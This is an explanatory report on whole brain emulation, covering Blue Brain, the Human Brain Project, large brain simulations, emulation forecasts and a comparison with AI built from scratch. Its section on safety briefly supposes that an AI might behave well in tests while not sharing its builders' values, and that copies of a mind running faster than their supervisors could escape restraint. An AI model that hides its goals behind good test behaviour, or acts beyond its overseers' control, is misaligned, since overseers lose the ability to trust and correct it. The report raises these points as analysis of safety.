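Henry Markram's Blue Brain project, the rival of IBM's cat-scale simulation, chose detail over size. Its main result, published in *Cell* in October 2015, was a reconstruction of about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex, with roughly 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The team sorted the neurons into 207 types by shape and electrical behaviour.

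The team had no wiring map, so it placed digital copies of measured neurons in a virtual block, treated places where their branches came close together as possible contacts, and removed contacts until the numbers matched measurements from real cortex. The model reproduced several published experiments that the team had not used to tune it. It also switched between synchronised and irregular activity when the simulated calcium level changed. This was a serious attempt to test a model against data, but the block had no senses or muscles and did not represent any particular rat's brain.

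In 2009 Markram said that a detailed model of the human brain was possible within ten years. In 2013 the European Commission chose his Human Brain Project for one of its largest research grants. The project was expected to cost about €1 billion over a decade, with roughly half coming from the Commission.

In July 2014 neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter that eventually gathered hundreds of signatures. They objected to how the project was run and to its narrow aims, after its leaders had dropped most of cognitive neuroscience from the core programme. They threatened to boycott the project unless the Commission reviewed it properly. A mediation panel agreed with much of the criticism, and in 2015 the project replaced its leadership structure, ending Markram's control. It then put more of its effort into shared tools, including brain atlases, an online research platform called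 EBRAINS, and computer models of individual epilepsy patients.

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million, without having simulated a human brain in detail. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024. Tangermann writes in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that past attempts such as the Human Brain Project "fell largely flat". That is fair measured against the project's original promise, but rather harsh on its atlases and epilepsy work. Other groups soon afterwards simulated as many neurons as the human brain has, but these neurons were much simpler than the ones Markram had in mind.

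### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

The closest successor to Blue Brain is a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations is Changing How We Study the Brain* (2025) describes it as a collaboration between Tadashi Yamazaki's group in Tokyo and Anton Arkhipov's at the Allen Institute. The model has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 brain regions. It has about 300 times as many neurons as the 2015 rat model.

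Arkhipov told GeekWire that each simulated neuron is a tree of hundreds of compartments, and that one second of brain activity took no more than 32 seconds to simulate. He said very detailed simulations often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller. The speed came partly from dividing the model among many nodes. Feng and colleagues report that the run used 145,728 nodes, which works out at about 62 neurons per node.

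The neurons are also simpler than "hundreds of compartments" suggests. The website of Neulite, the simulation software, describes the neuron model as "perisomatic", meaning "around the cell body". In models of this type, only the cell body has ion channels that open and close with voltage, and the branches conduct signals passively. Real branches also have these channels, which can make nearby inputs amplify one another. The Fugaku model therefore includes only part of what Sandberg and Bostrom's level 5 requires.

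The data came from two Allen Institute collections. The Cell Types Database describes the shapes and electrical behaviour of individual neurons, and the Connectivity Atlas describes how strongly one region projects to another. Neither lists which neuron connects to which, so the modellers had to generate those connections. Arkhipov said the model also lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input, and that all three would need much more data than anyone has.

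Arkhipov expects that a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit in Fugaku's memory. If running time grows in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating one second of macaque brain activity would take about six hours. One second of human brain activity at the same level of detail would take about three and a half days on a machine of Fugaku's speed, if the simulation fitted at all. These figures are rough because a node with more neurons might use its processors more efficiently.

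### Human-scale runs with simple neurons

Simulations on the scale of the human brain use point neurons, as IBM's cat-scale simulation did. The first to reach 86 billion neurons seems to have been the Digital Brain, which a Chinese group published in 2024. Feng and colleagues report that it had 47.8 trillion synapses and ran on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). The LineShine model has about twice as many synapses and runs on ordinary processors with a total of 11.2 million cores.

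European researchers have aimed for a similar size on GPUs. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) write in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* that their software could handle 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on JUPITER, a new supercomputer in Germany. Tangermann reports this as a demonstration, but the paper presents it as a projection.

The largest network that Golosio and colleagues actually simulated used 1,024 GPUs on an Italian machine. At 225,000 neurons per GPU, it had about 230 million neurons, a little over 1% of the JUPITER figure. To estimate larger sizes, they had four GPUs build their shares of a huge network without building the rest. From this they could estimate how much memory each GPU would need and how long construction would take, but not how fast the network would run, because no spikes pass between the missing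 parts.

They also simulated 32 areas of macaque cortex involved in vision, representing each by a patch of one square millimetre. The simulation ran about 15 times slower than real time. Each GPU had enough memory for only one area, so the model needed at least 32 GPUs. The table compares this simulation with other large ones. The figures for the K computer, Fugaku's predecessor, come from *Digital Twin Brain* (2023).

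| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Hardware | Time to simulate one second | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K computer, 2010s | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | points | 82,944 nodes | 41 minutes | random benchmark network |
| Macaque visual cortex, 2025 | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | points | 32 GPUs | 15 seconds | statistics for each area and pair of areas |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | branched, hundreds of compartments | 145,728 nodes | up to 32 seconds | connection strengths between regions |
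| Human scale on LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | points | 18,432 nodes | not stated | brain imaging, then random choice |

Feng and colleagues report that the main part of a run took about 49 minutes of computing, but not how long a period of brain activity it simulated, so the slowdown could be modest or enormous. The slowdown is probably the most important number missing from the paper for judging whether a human-scale model could do useful work.

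### Why the same number of neurons does not make an emulation

The team based the LineShine model on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and divided the cortex into 18,432 voxels, far larger than those of an electron microscope. It distributed 16 billion neurons among these voxels in proportion to their volume of grey matter. It put the other 70 billion neurons, most of which belong to the cerebellum, into only 1,536 voxels. An average voxel therefore holds about 870,000 neurons in the cortex and 46 million elsewhere.

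The team used a second kind of MRI scan, which tracks how water diffuses along bundles of nerve fibres, to estimate how strongly each voxel connects to every other. The program treats these estimates as probabilities. If the estimated share of voxel A's connections that go to voxel B is 2%, the program sends about 2% of them there and picks the neurons at random. It draws the strength and delay of each synapse from a bell curve. Starting the random number generator from a different value would produce a different simulated brain with the same averages.

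Very little of this wiring comes from measurement. About 20,000 voxels give at most 400 million pairs to estimate, or one estimate for every 250,000 synapses. If a particular person were scanned, those 400 million numbers would come from their brain, but the rest of the wiring would still be random. The model might share some broad features with that person's brain, but it could not contain their memories.

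CerebroSim can use this randomness to save memory. Instead of storing a neuron's synapses, it can recreate them from the same random seed each time the neuron fires, then discard them. In a test on a small part of the brain, a more compact index alone reduced memory use to 65% of the original, and combining the index with this method reduced it to 22%. Golosio and colleagues note that the Digital Brain does not store information about individual synapses either.

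An emulation could not use this shortcut, because no seed will reproduce the connections measured in a real brain. The shortcut also fails once synapses change through learning, since the program would have to store every change. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity for a different reason, saying that biologists do not yet know enough to set its parameters across the whole brain.

LineShine could probably run without the shortcut. The nodes used in the run have about 10.6 petabytes of memory in total, or roughly 100 bytes for each of 100 trillion synapses, which should be enough to store measured wiring for simple neurons. If the human brain has ten times as many synapses, as some estimates suggest, there would be only about 10 bytes for each, barely more than the 8 that Sandberg and Bostrom assumed.

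A harder question is whether an emulation needs exact wiring, or whether the right wiring statistics could conceivably be enough for a generic brain. The evidence from the fly is discouraging, because the Berkeley model almost never responded properly to sugar after the team shuffled its connection strengths. Mammalian cortex may depend less on precise inherited wiring and more on learning, in which case a roughly wired model could learn to work properly from experience. But the LineShine and Fugaku models cannot learn, so they cannot be used to test this idea.

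### What modellers want from them

Most people who build these models do not claim to have emulated anything. Arkhipov presented the Fugaku run as a test of technical feasibility, and told GeekWire that a model can run on a supercomputer and still be incomplete or wrong. According to Tangermann, Thomas Nowotny, who works on brain simulation at the University of Sussex, said more bluntly that modellers may be able to match a brain's size but "can't make simulations of the brain".

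Their main argument for building the models anyway is that a simulation allows experiments that are slow or impossible in living tissue. A researcher could weaken one type of inhibitory neuron throughout the cortex, see whether a seizure starts, and repeat the experiment with a single change. This is useful even if the model is not an emulation, as long as it gets the relevant mechanism right.

A smaller model shows how this can work. The Allen Institute's *Computational Modeling* describes a simulation of the mouse's primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Mismatches between its electrical signals and recordings from living mice pointed to something the model lacked, and the match improved when modellers added feedback from a higher area. According to a 2026 article from the institute, its models of this kind include one with 230,000 neurons, a tiny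 fraction of the number in the human-scale runs.

A simulation's size may itself affect what it can do. Markus Diesmann, who leads the planned JUPITER simulation, told New Scientist that large networks "can do qualitatively different things than small ones", according to Tangermann. One technical reason to take this seriously is that modellers who scale down a network have to give each neuron fewer inputs or let more neurons share the same ones, and both change how the neurons fire together. Simulating the network at full size avoids this distortion but doesn't correct wrong connections, and Diesmann doesn't specify in the quoted remark which new abilities to expect.

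The medical claims for the LineShine model go well beyond the evidence. Feng and colleagues write that their software makes human-brain models practical for studying brain disorders. They show the activity of 5,638 neurons in a "normal" and an "epilepsy" version, and describe the epilepsy version as more irregular and less stable. They do not compare either version with recordings from patients. They also acknowledge a mismatch between the output of such simulations and brain scans, which they call a promising direction for research.

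### Intelligence and running time

None of these simulations comes close to testing intelligence. The LineShine model imitates a brain at rest, and the macaque model imitates one under light anaesthesia. Golosio and colleagues validated the macaque model by checking that their new code produced spikes similar to those from an earlier version of their software. This is good engineering practice for catching programming errors, but it would not show whether a monkey with that wiring could recognise an object.

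The runs show that existing machines can hold 86 billion point neurons and pass spikes between them. That removes one possible objection to emulation, at least if point neurons are detailed enough. Emulation may instead need branched neurons with ion channels. The largest run so far with neurons of that kind covers the cortex of a mouse, and the human brain has nearly 10,000 times as many neurons.

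Speed would become a serious obstacle if a model had to learn. Suppose a future version of the Fugaku model could do so. At 32 times slower than real time, it would need the entire supercomputer for almost 15 months to learn a task that takes a real mouse two weeks. A simulated generic human brain with the same slowdown would take 320 years to reach the age of ten. A copy of an educated adult could skip childhood, but it would require the individual wiring that all these models lack.

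## Emulation compared with AI built from scratch

Most forecasters expect AI built from scratch to match people at nearly all intellectual work well before anyone emulates a human brain. If they are right, emulation will come too late to be a route to machine intelligence. It could still help science and medicine. Some people also hope that a copied human would be safer than an AI, but the arguments for that are weaker than they first appear.

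### Where the date 2064 comes from

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, made an unusually explicit forecast. A Monte Carlo model picks its uncertain inputs at random, works out the result, and repeats this many times to see how often each result comes up. Sandberg, who had co-written the 2008 roadmap, ran 100,000 scenarios with these inputs:

| Input | How Sandberg chose it |
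|---|---|
| Level of detail needed | around detailed electrophysiology, give or take about one level of the roadmap's scale |
| Money for the computer | $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold step equally likely |
| Computing power per dollar | an S-shaped curve through a random resample of past data, so that growth eventually stops |
| Start of large-scale research | some time in the 30 years after 2014 |
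| Time to develop scanning | about 10 years from that start, with a standard deviation of 10 |
| Time to learn to interpret scans | a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years |

The first three inputs give a date for affordable hardware, and the others give dates for scanning and neuroscience. Emulation arrives when the last of the three is ready:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

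Suppose the hardware is ready in 2050 and research starts in 2030. If scanning takes 12 years and the neuroscience takes 25, scanning is ready in 2042 and the neuroscience in 2055. Emulation needs all three, so it arrives in 2055.

Emulation arrived by 2053 in a quarter of the successful scenarios, by 2064 in half and by 2080 in three-quarters. It arrived before 2040 in only 2.4%. But in 20% of all scenarios computers never became good enough, so the model's overall chance of emulation by 2064 is about 40%. Even that figure depends on someone working out how to interpret a scan, which Sandberg called the hardest part to estimate.

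The date also depends heavily on the computing curve. With older data on computer prices, the median moved to 2059, and 51% of scenarios never succeeded. With a plain exponential curve, which has no ceiling but misses the faster growth after 2000, the median was 2115. Sandberg's assumptions about brains were the same in all three versions, so the 56-year range in the medians comes from computing alone.

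*Computing Cost Floor Soon*, a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson, disputes the ceiling. Hanson finds it wildly implausible that computing costs would soon stop falling forever, while artificial hardware was still more expensive than a brain. He also objects to the assumption that the largest possible budget never grows, which implies that the economy stops growing too. His criticism is a good reason to ignore the share of scenarios that fail, but it does not establish an early date, since the version without a ceiling gave the latest date.

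Zanichelli and colleagues concluded in 2025 that data is now the main obstacle. If they are right, the choice of computing curve matters less, and the forecast depends mostly on the time allowed for neuroscience. That time is a guess, and Sandberg described the whole model as little more than a combination of his own guesses.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which RAND published in April 2026, wrongly credits the 2008 roadmap with a 50% probability of emulation by 2064. The roadmap concluded more loosely that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiology is detailed enough. Sandberg's later paper gives a median of exactly 2064, so RAND probably confused the two. RAND also omits the condition that emulation ever arrives. It discloses that language models did most of the drafting and that people checked the facts.

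### What neuroscientists expect

Neuroscientists give a much later date. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of*, surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024. They asked by which year respondents were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of each species. The median answers were:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
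|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The dates for human brain emulation are coarse because respondents chose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125, then to 2150 and 2200. The standard was also demanding, because the emulation had to behave indistinguishably from the original brain.

Most of the survey was about memory. Of the respondents, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths. Only 45.6% agreed that someone could in principle read a specific memory from a complete static snapshot of a brain, even one that included its molecules, and 32.1% disagreed. The two results are consistent, because knowing where the brain stores information is easier than knowing how to decode it.

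Survey respondents also considered brains preserved with chemical fixatives and then stored in the cold, assuming the procedure had worked perfectly. Their median estimate was a 41% chance that such a brain would retain enough information to decode at least some memories. But the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so relatively few respondents gave estimates near the median.

Respondents' median estimate for a full emulation of a preserved brain was 40% if researchers had recordings only from other animals of the species. It rose to 62% if they had also recorded from the same animal while it was alive. Respondents seem to agree that a wiring map needs accompanying recordings.

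The respondents may not be typical. The survey went to specialists in the physical basis of memory, who were offered $75, and to people listed in the booklets of a computational neuroscience conference, who were offered $20. Only 12.1% of the first group and 7.3% of the second responded, and 230 people finished. People who find brain preservation interesting were probably more willing to spend 20 minutes on the survey. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues found no significant demographic differences between those who finished and those who gave up, but they could not compare the more than 90% who never started. Kendziorra, who co-wrote the study, works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in the subject.

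The memory specialists' median estimate for decoding a preserved brain was 30%, compared with 50% for the conference group, but there were too few specialists for the difference to be statistically significant.

People who work on emulation are more optimistic. The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists expect complete fruit fly and zebrafish emulations in three to eight years and a human one in a few decades. Schons also thinks a human emulation is likely within a few decades. These forecasts are not independent, because Schons led the 2025 report on which the institute's article is based and the institute's Anton Arkhipov co-wrote it. Their forecasts are much earlier than the survey's, even for small animals. The institute's latest date for a fly is 2034, while the median neuroscientist surveyed expected a worm emulation in 2045. This may be partly because a model can meet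 the 2025 report's minimum requirements for an emulation without being indistinguishable from the animal.

### AI in late 2026

AI researchers can measure their progress more easily, although their tests soon become too easy for new models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For GPT-4, released in 2023, the estimate is about three and a half minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

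ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that people can solve completely, shows a similar pattern. When it appeared in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard supporting software and 99.9% with software that used features designed by OpenAI. The foundation does not claim that this makes Astra an AGI. The difference between the two scores shows that a benchmark measures the whole system, including the software around the model.

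These results do not show how well AI would do a whole job, with unclear goals and months between decisions. RAND notes that leading benchmarks often stop being informative within two years because models reach the top scores, and that test questions leak into training data. It suggests more practical signs that AGI might be close, such as AI completing software projects that take people several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. METR's last firm reading was sixteen hours, or two working days, which is well short of several weeks.

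Forecasts of AGI differ widely, partly because they have different targets. The table sets RAND's summary of them beside the forecasts for human emulation.

| Who | What they forecast | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets and models based on computing trends | AGI, under various definitions | 2030s |
| AI researchers, surveyed in 2023 | machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 |
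| AI researchers, surveyed in 2023 | full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Sandberg, 2014 | human brain emulation, if it ever arrives | 2064 |
| Neuroscientists, surveyed in 2024 | human brain emulation | 2125 |
| Schons and the Allen Institute, 2026 | human brain emulation | a few decades away |

The AI researchers' estimate of 2047 is 13 years earlier than the estimate from a survey only a year before, and rewording the question can change the answer by 10 to 15 years. Some heads of AI laboratories expect AGI within one to four years. RAND found that people with the same training, organisation and data still disagree, so better definitions would not remove all the disagreement.

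In most comparisons, AI arrives before emulation. The main exception is full automation of labour, whose median date of 2116 is later than Sandberg's for emulation. But full automation depends on employers installing machines in every job, and a working emulation would face the same delay.

### The old case for copying a brain

The traditional argument for emulation is that it copies a system already known to be intelligent, so nobody has to understand intelligence first. This looked like an advantage in 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom added that emulation had a well-defined goal and might be achieved by extending existing technology, whereas AI had no clear measure of how far off success was.

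Emulation's two advantages over AI built from scratch, that it needs no complete theory of intelligence and that its progress is easier to measure, have both weakened. Developers built large language models without such a theory, by training large networks on huge amounts of text and finding out afterwards what the networks could do. AI now has dozens of benchmarks, while emulation still lacks an agreed test of success. Emulation has some clear physical milestones, such as the volume of brain mapped, but mapping more of a brain does not necessarily bring a working emulation closer.

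Emulation also requires very detailed knowledge of neurons instead of a theory of intelligence. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo posted online in 2026, divides this knowledge by timescale. Researchers understand fairly well how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds. They understand much less about how its synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and how its wiring changes over days and weeks. To model these slower changes, they need to know how a given type of neuron, in a given state, changes after receiving particular inputs for a particular length of time. They cannot watch these changes happen throughout a brain, because a scan of every synapse captures only one moment.

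The memo is useful because it attaches numbers to its reasoning, but the numbers are rough. The language model Claude helped write the memo and wrote most of the appendices containing the estimates.

Partial knowledge of the brain might also help AI before emulation is possible, as IARPA hoped when it funded a map of mouse cortex. So far this has rarely happened. The memo lists 20 major advances in deep learning and identifies only two that drew heavily on neuroscience, the original idea of a neural network (1958) and convolutional networks, used for images (1989). Based on this count and on research spending, it estimates that an extra $100 million for emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. The past may be a poor guide if AI reaches a limit that only brain research can overcome. The memo allows for a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that saves five years,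 but describes this as generous.

### Data, money and usefulness along the way

Language models learned from text that people had already written and put online. No comparable supply of brain data exists, so researchers have to produce it with microscopes and electrodes. An AI company that needs more data can often buy it, or have existing models generate it and check the results automatically. But synthetic brain recordings can't replace real ones when the purpose is to learn what a real brain does.

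The difference in money is just as large. The memo puts global spending on AI research and development at $100–200 billion a year. One year of that is at least ten times the $10 billion suggested as a starting figure for a human emulation. Lack of money therefore cannot fully explain why emulation is behind. Investors prefer AI partly because each improvement gives them something to sell.

A half-finished emulation would not be half as clever as a person and might do no intellectual work at all, so its early uses are in research. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that even a parts list of the brain would be immensely useful to researchers, as genome data have been to biologists. The Allen Institute hopes that brain models will help researchers study Alzheimer's disease, ALS and addiction, and test drugs on a computer first. Schons would use emulations to find nature's solutions to computing problems.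 These are good reasons to fund the research, but most of them would justify funding neuroscience even if nobody ever completed a human emulation.

Emulations and AI systems are both software that people can copy, so ease of copying does not favour emulation. An emulation has an advantage only if the copied skills or memories exist in one person and an AI cannot learn them with fewer resources.

### Would anyone pay to run an emulation?

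The memo covers when emulation might arrive relative to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and whether its arrival would matter. It forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, with no realistic path to human emulation in that time. It also argues that emulation would cost too much to compete even if it arrived sooner.

Memory is the main reason an emulation would cost so much to run. A human brain model whose synapses can learn would need roughly 1 to 3.5 petabytes. An H100, a common AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation would need about 10,000 to 40,000 of them. The memo uses 20,000 as its central figure. At $2 an hour for each chip, an emulation would cost $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 an hour for a senior office worker.

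A faster emulation would do more work in that hour, but the hardware limits its speed. With 20,000 chips, each would hold about 4.3 million neurons and need about 11 microseconds to update them. The model advances in steps of 100 microseconds. To run at five times human speed, it has to finish each step in 20 microseconds, which leaves about nine for passing messages between chips. At ten times human speed, it would have only 10 microseconds, less than the update alone requires. Such a machine would be far too slow to run a military staff of emulations that think 100 times faster than people.

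At one to five times human speed, an hour of the emulation's work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, or 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of the office worker's. The same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading language model. The memo projects that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. One per cent of those could run 20 emulations.

This cost estimate is the most useful part of the memo, but it applies to an emulation that arrives soon. According to the 2008 roadmap, memory per dollar grew tenfold every 4.8 years. If that continued, a 40-fold to 200-fold cost difference would disappear in about 8 to 11 years. In some of Sandberg's scenarios, the neuroscience arrives so long after the hardware that a million dollars runs hundreds of emulations, or vastly more, from the start. Cheaper chips would also make AI cheaper, so emulations could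 become cheaper than people and still be more expensive than AI.

It might be possible to compress an emulation by training a smaller network to imitate it. According to the memo, this is plausible for a person's next few seconds of behaviour but much less plausible for how their beliefs change over years. A network trained only to match behaviour would also be a simulation rather than an emulation, which would remove the main reason for copying the brain.

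The memo concludes that emulation could matter during the arrival of AGI only if governments halted AI development for long enough to build one. It then estimates how much an early investment would help. Suppose the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, building an emulation takes T months, and the investment saves Δ months. The investment makes a difference only if the halt lasts T months and then collapses during the extra Δ months that would otherwise have been necessary. The probability of this is about

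h × Δ × e^(−hT),

which is greatest when h = 1/T. The memo estimates that $100 million would save 0.3 months and that T would be 12 months. The highest possible probability is then 0.3 / (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%. The memo also gives only a 1% chance to a world in which such a halt happens and emulations are useful for safety, so it judges large early investments a poor way to reduce the risks of AI.

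The formula is sound, but nobody can measure most of the numbers in it. If early research saved three months instead of 0.3, the benefit would be about ten times as large. The conclusion also considers only AI risk, not the medical and scientific benefits.

### Could advanced AI speed up emulation?

AI already speeds up the analysis of brain scans, and better AI would probably help more. Reviewers spent 3.5 hours per neuron checking the human tissue sample. At that rate, checking a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours, more than any human workforce could manage, so mapping a human brain depends on AI. AI could also design experiments, write simulation software and search for simpler neuron models.

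Cheaper analysis saves more money than time. Free proofreading would remove most of Wellcome's estimated cost for a map of a mouse brain, but imaging would still take about five years. A project could buy more microscopes, but somebody would have to build, install and maintain them, and all the tissue would still have to be imaged.

The memo estimates what this would take for a human brain. Workers or robots would cut it into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre. Each block would spend four or five days in chemical baths and gels and need about an hour and a half of handling. The handling adds up to 1.8 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,000 people. Imaging all the blocks within the year would take about 16,000 microscopes, whose parts would cost around $1–2 billion. A three-month scan would need about four times as many microscopes, and the chemistry would still take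 several weeks.

Even this plan assumes imaging at LICONN's resolution and ExA-SPIM's speed, a combination nobody has yet achieved. Imaging a human brain with LICONN's present equipment would take about 900,000 years of microscope time.

One way to find out how neurons change over time is to grow human neurons in dishes, stimulate them, preserve them and measure what changed. The neurons take one to three months to mature, no matter how intelligent the person or machine running the experiment is. Nobody knows how many measurements an emulation would need, but the memo estimates that a million would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion.

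Researchers could simulate the molecules inside synapses instead of growing cells. Superintelligent AI might help most with this part of the work, because it could improve the simulation methods as well as choose which simulations to run. At present, a single simulated measurement would cost roughly $20,000 to $2 million, compared with $30 to $100 for a real one. A simulation records every step, whereas a preserved cell shows only the end state, but this advantage is unlikely to make up for the difference in cost without much better algorithms.

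Tests would also take time. Before destroying a human brain to scan it, researchers would want to emulate at least one mouse, and perhaps many mice and some monkeys, to check that the scan had captured everything important. Testing whether an emulated mouse forgets at the same rate as a real one over six months would mean waiting six months for the real one. The memo estimates that superintelligent AI with about $10 billion of equipment could produce a human emulation in six months if everything worked the first time, but that more than a year is more realistic. That is much faster than a forecast of 2125 implies, but the period begins only once superintelligent AI exists.

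The memo argues that such an AI is unlikely to find a fundamentally better scanner. A living brain contains petabytes of information spread through more than a litre of tissue, and no known signal can carry that much out without doing damage. This argument is reasonable against the scanners people have thought of but weaker against unknown ones, and the memo acknowledges that the search for those was not thorough.

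If emulation becomes practical only with the help of advanced AI, AI will have arrived first. Emulation would then not have been an alternative route to machine intelligence, and people would be building emulations for other reasons.

### Would an emulation be safer?

One of those reasons might be safety. Zanichelli and colleagues say one motive for emulation is the hope that AI with a brain's architecture would be easier to align with human values, so that it reliably acts on them. Schons began his research for similar reasons but has become less certain as AI has advanced quickly.

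One reason to hope that an emulation would be safer than an AI built from scratch is that a faithful copy of a kind person would care about people for the same reasons the original does. People also have long experience of judging one another, and could choose to copy someone whose behaviour they had observed for decades. An AI trained from scratch has no such history, and it might behave well in tests without sharing its builders' values.

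But a faithful copy would include the original's faults. People lie, hold grudges and convince themselves that their own interests are good for everyone. If the original had a hidden weakness for power, every copy would have it. The person's record would come from an ordinary life, with one body, limited power and other people to restrain them, so it would not show how they would behave as a thousand copies, some running faster than their supervisors.

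A poor copy might be less trustworthy than either the person or an AI. According to the memo, small chemical changes can have large effects on the mind. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair the formation of memories, and common antidepressants alter emotional responses. But people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. This suggests that a model with slightly wrong learning rules could talk quite normally while its judgement and personality slowly changed. A short interview might not reveal the problem, and the result could be someone who is, in the memo's words, "effectively drunk or insane".

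It is debatable whether an emulation would be easier to inspect than an AI. According to the memo, researchers can see more of what happens inside language models than inside emulations, and will have put more effort into testing them. But an emulation would also be software, so its operators could record every simulated spike. Neuroscientists have decades of findings about what brain regions do, but nobody can yet reliably read a person's intentions from their neurons. Access to the data would not be enough to understand either kind of machine.

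Some people propose starting with a trusted emulation and gradually making it more intelligent, to produce something both powerful and humane. Making someone far more intelligent is a much bigger change than giving them an antidepressant, and nobody knows which of their values would survive. Others suggest studying an emulation as a working example of human values, without giving it any power. That would require fewer copies, but one person's values do not represent everyone's. The memo adds that researchers can already interview living people and that language models have learned a great deal about human morality from text.

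The people who control an emulation could also be a danger. They could copy it without its consent, alter it, or reset it whenever it refused an order. If one version in a thousand agreed to help with something terrible, they could delete the others and copy that one. An emulation's good character would therefore be little protection against someone with full access to its file. Much of this also applies to a stolen AI model, but a human mind has additional weaknesses to exploit, such as fear of pain and love for people outside the machine.

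### Consciousness and moral status

Threatening or deleting an emulation matters morally in itself if the emulation can have experiences. Functionalists think it could, because they define a mental state by how it responds to inputs, affects other states and produces behaviour. On this view, a computer that reproduced the brain's causal organisation closely enough would also reproduce its pain.

David Chalmers's thought experiment about replacing neurons one at a time with chips supports this view. If each chip does exactly what the neuron did, the person's behaviour never changes. So if their experience faded during the replacement, they would go on sincerely describing a vivid red while seeing almost nothing, and would never notice. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the experience would remain. The argument requires chips that do exactly what neurons do, and Chirimuuta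 doubts that electronics could provide them.

On the biological view, consciousness depends on physical processes in living tissue, just as digestion does. John Searle compared simulating a mind to simulating a rainstorm, which leaves nobody wet. On this view, an emulation could describe pain accurately and still feel nothing. Functionalists answer that thinking may be more like arithmetic than like rain, since a simulated calculator really adds numbers. Searle's supporters can reply that consciousness is not obviously a kind of calculation. No experiment has settled which comparison is right.

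Emulation makes this disagreement sharper than current AI does. A functionalist can doubt that a language model is conscious, because it is organised so differently from a brain and has learned from people's descriptions of their feelings. Those reasons for doubt largely disappear with a faithful emulation. Someone who holds the biological view can deny that either is conscious, however accurate the emulation is.

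Emulations could suffer long before any of them is a faithful copy, because researchers will probably run many faulty versions of a mouse, monkey or human brain first. A model with too little neural inhibition might have constant seizures. Another might have pain circuits that never switch off but no working connection to its simulated muscles, so it could not cry out or pull away. Its developers would see only strange activity and might restart it repeatedly to find the error.

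The same uncertainty applies to all of those thousand runs. If functionalism is right and the model is detailed enough, nearly all of them could involve suffering, but if the biological view is right, none would. Giving functionalism a 10% chance therefore implies something closer to a 10% chance of a thousand painful episodes than to a certainty of a hundred. That is a good reason for caution even if the most likely outcome is that nobody is harmed.

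Developers could take some precautions with little effort, such as leaving out pain signals that a test does not need, stopping a run when its activity becomes abnormal, and saving a model's state instead of deleting it. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a simulated body may not need to feel the pain of inflammation. They also warn that a human emulation might find a basic virtual environment confining and could need a much more convincing one for its long-term well-being, though this would take little extra computing.

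It is harder to decide what people could ask of a working emulation. The economic case depends on owners being able to copy the emulation, run it all day and switch it off when the job is finished. If the emulation is a conscious person, doing this without consent would be seriously wrong. The original person's consent would not clearly cover the copies, which might change their minds once they learned what their lives were like.
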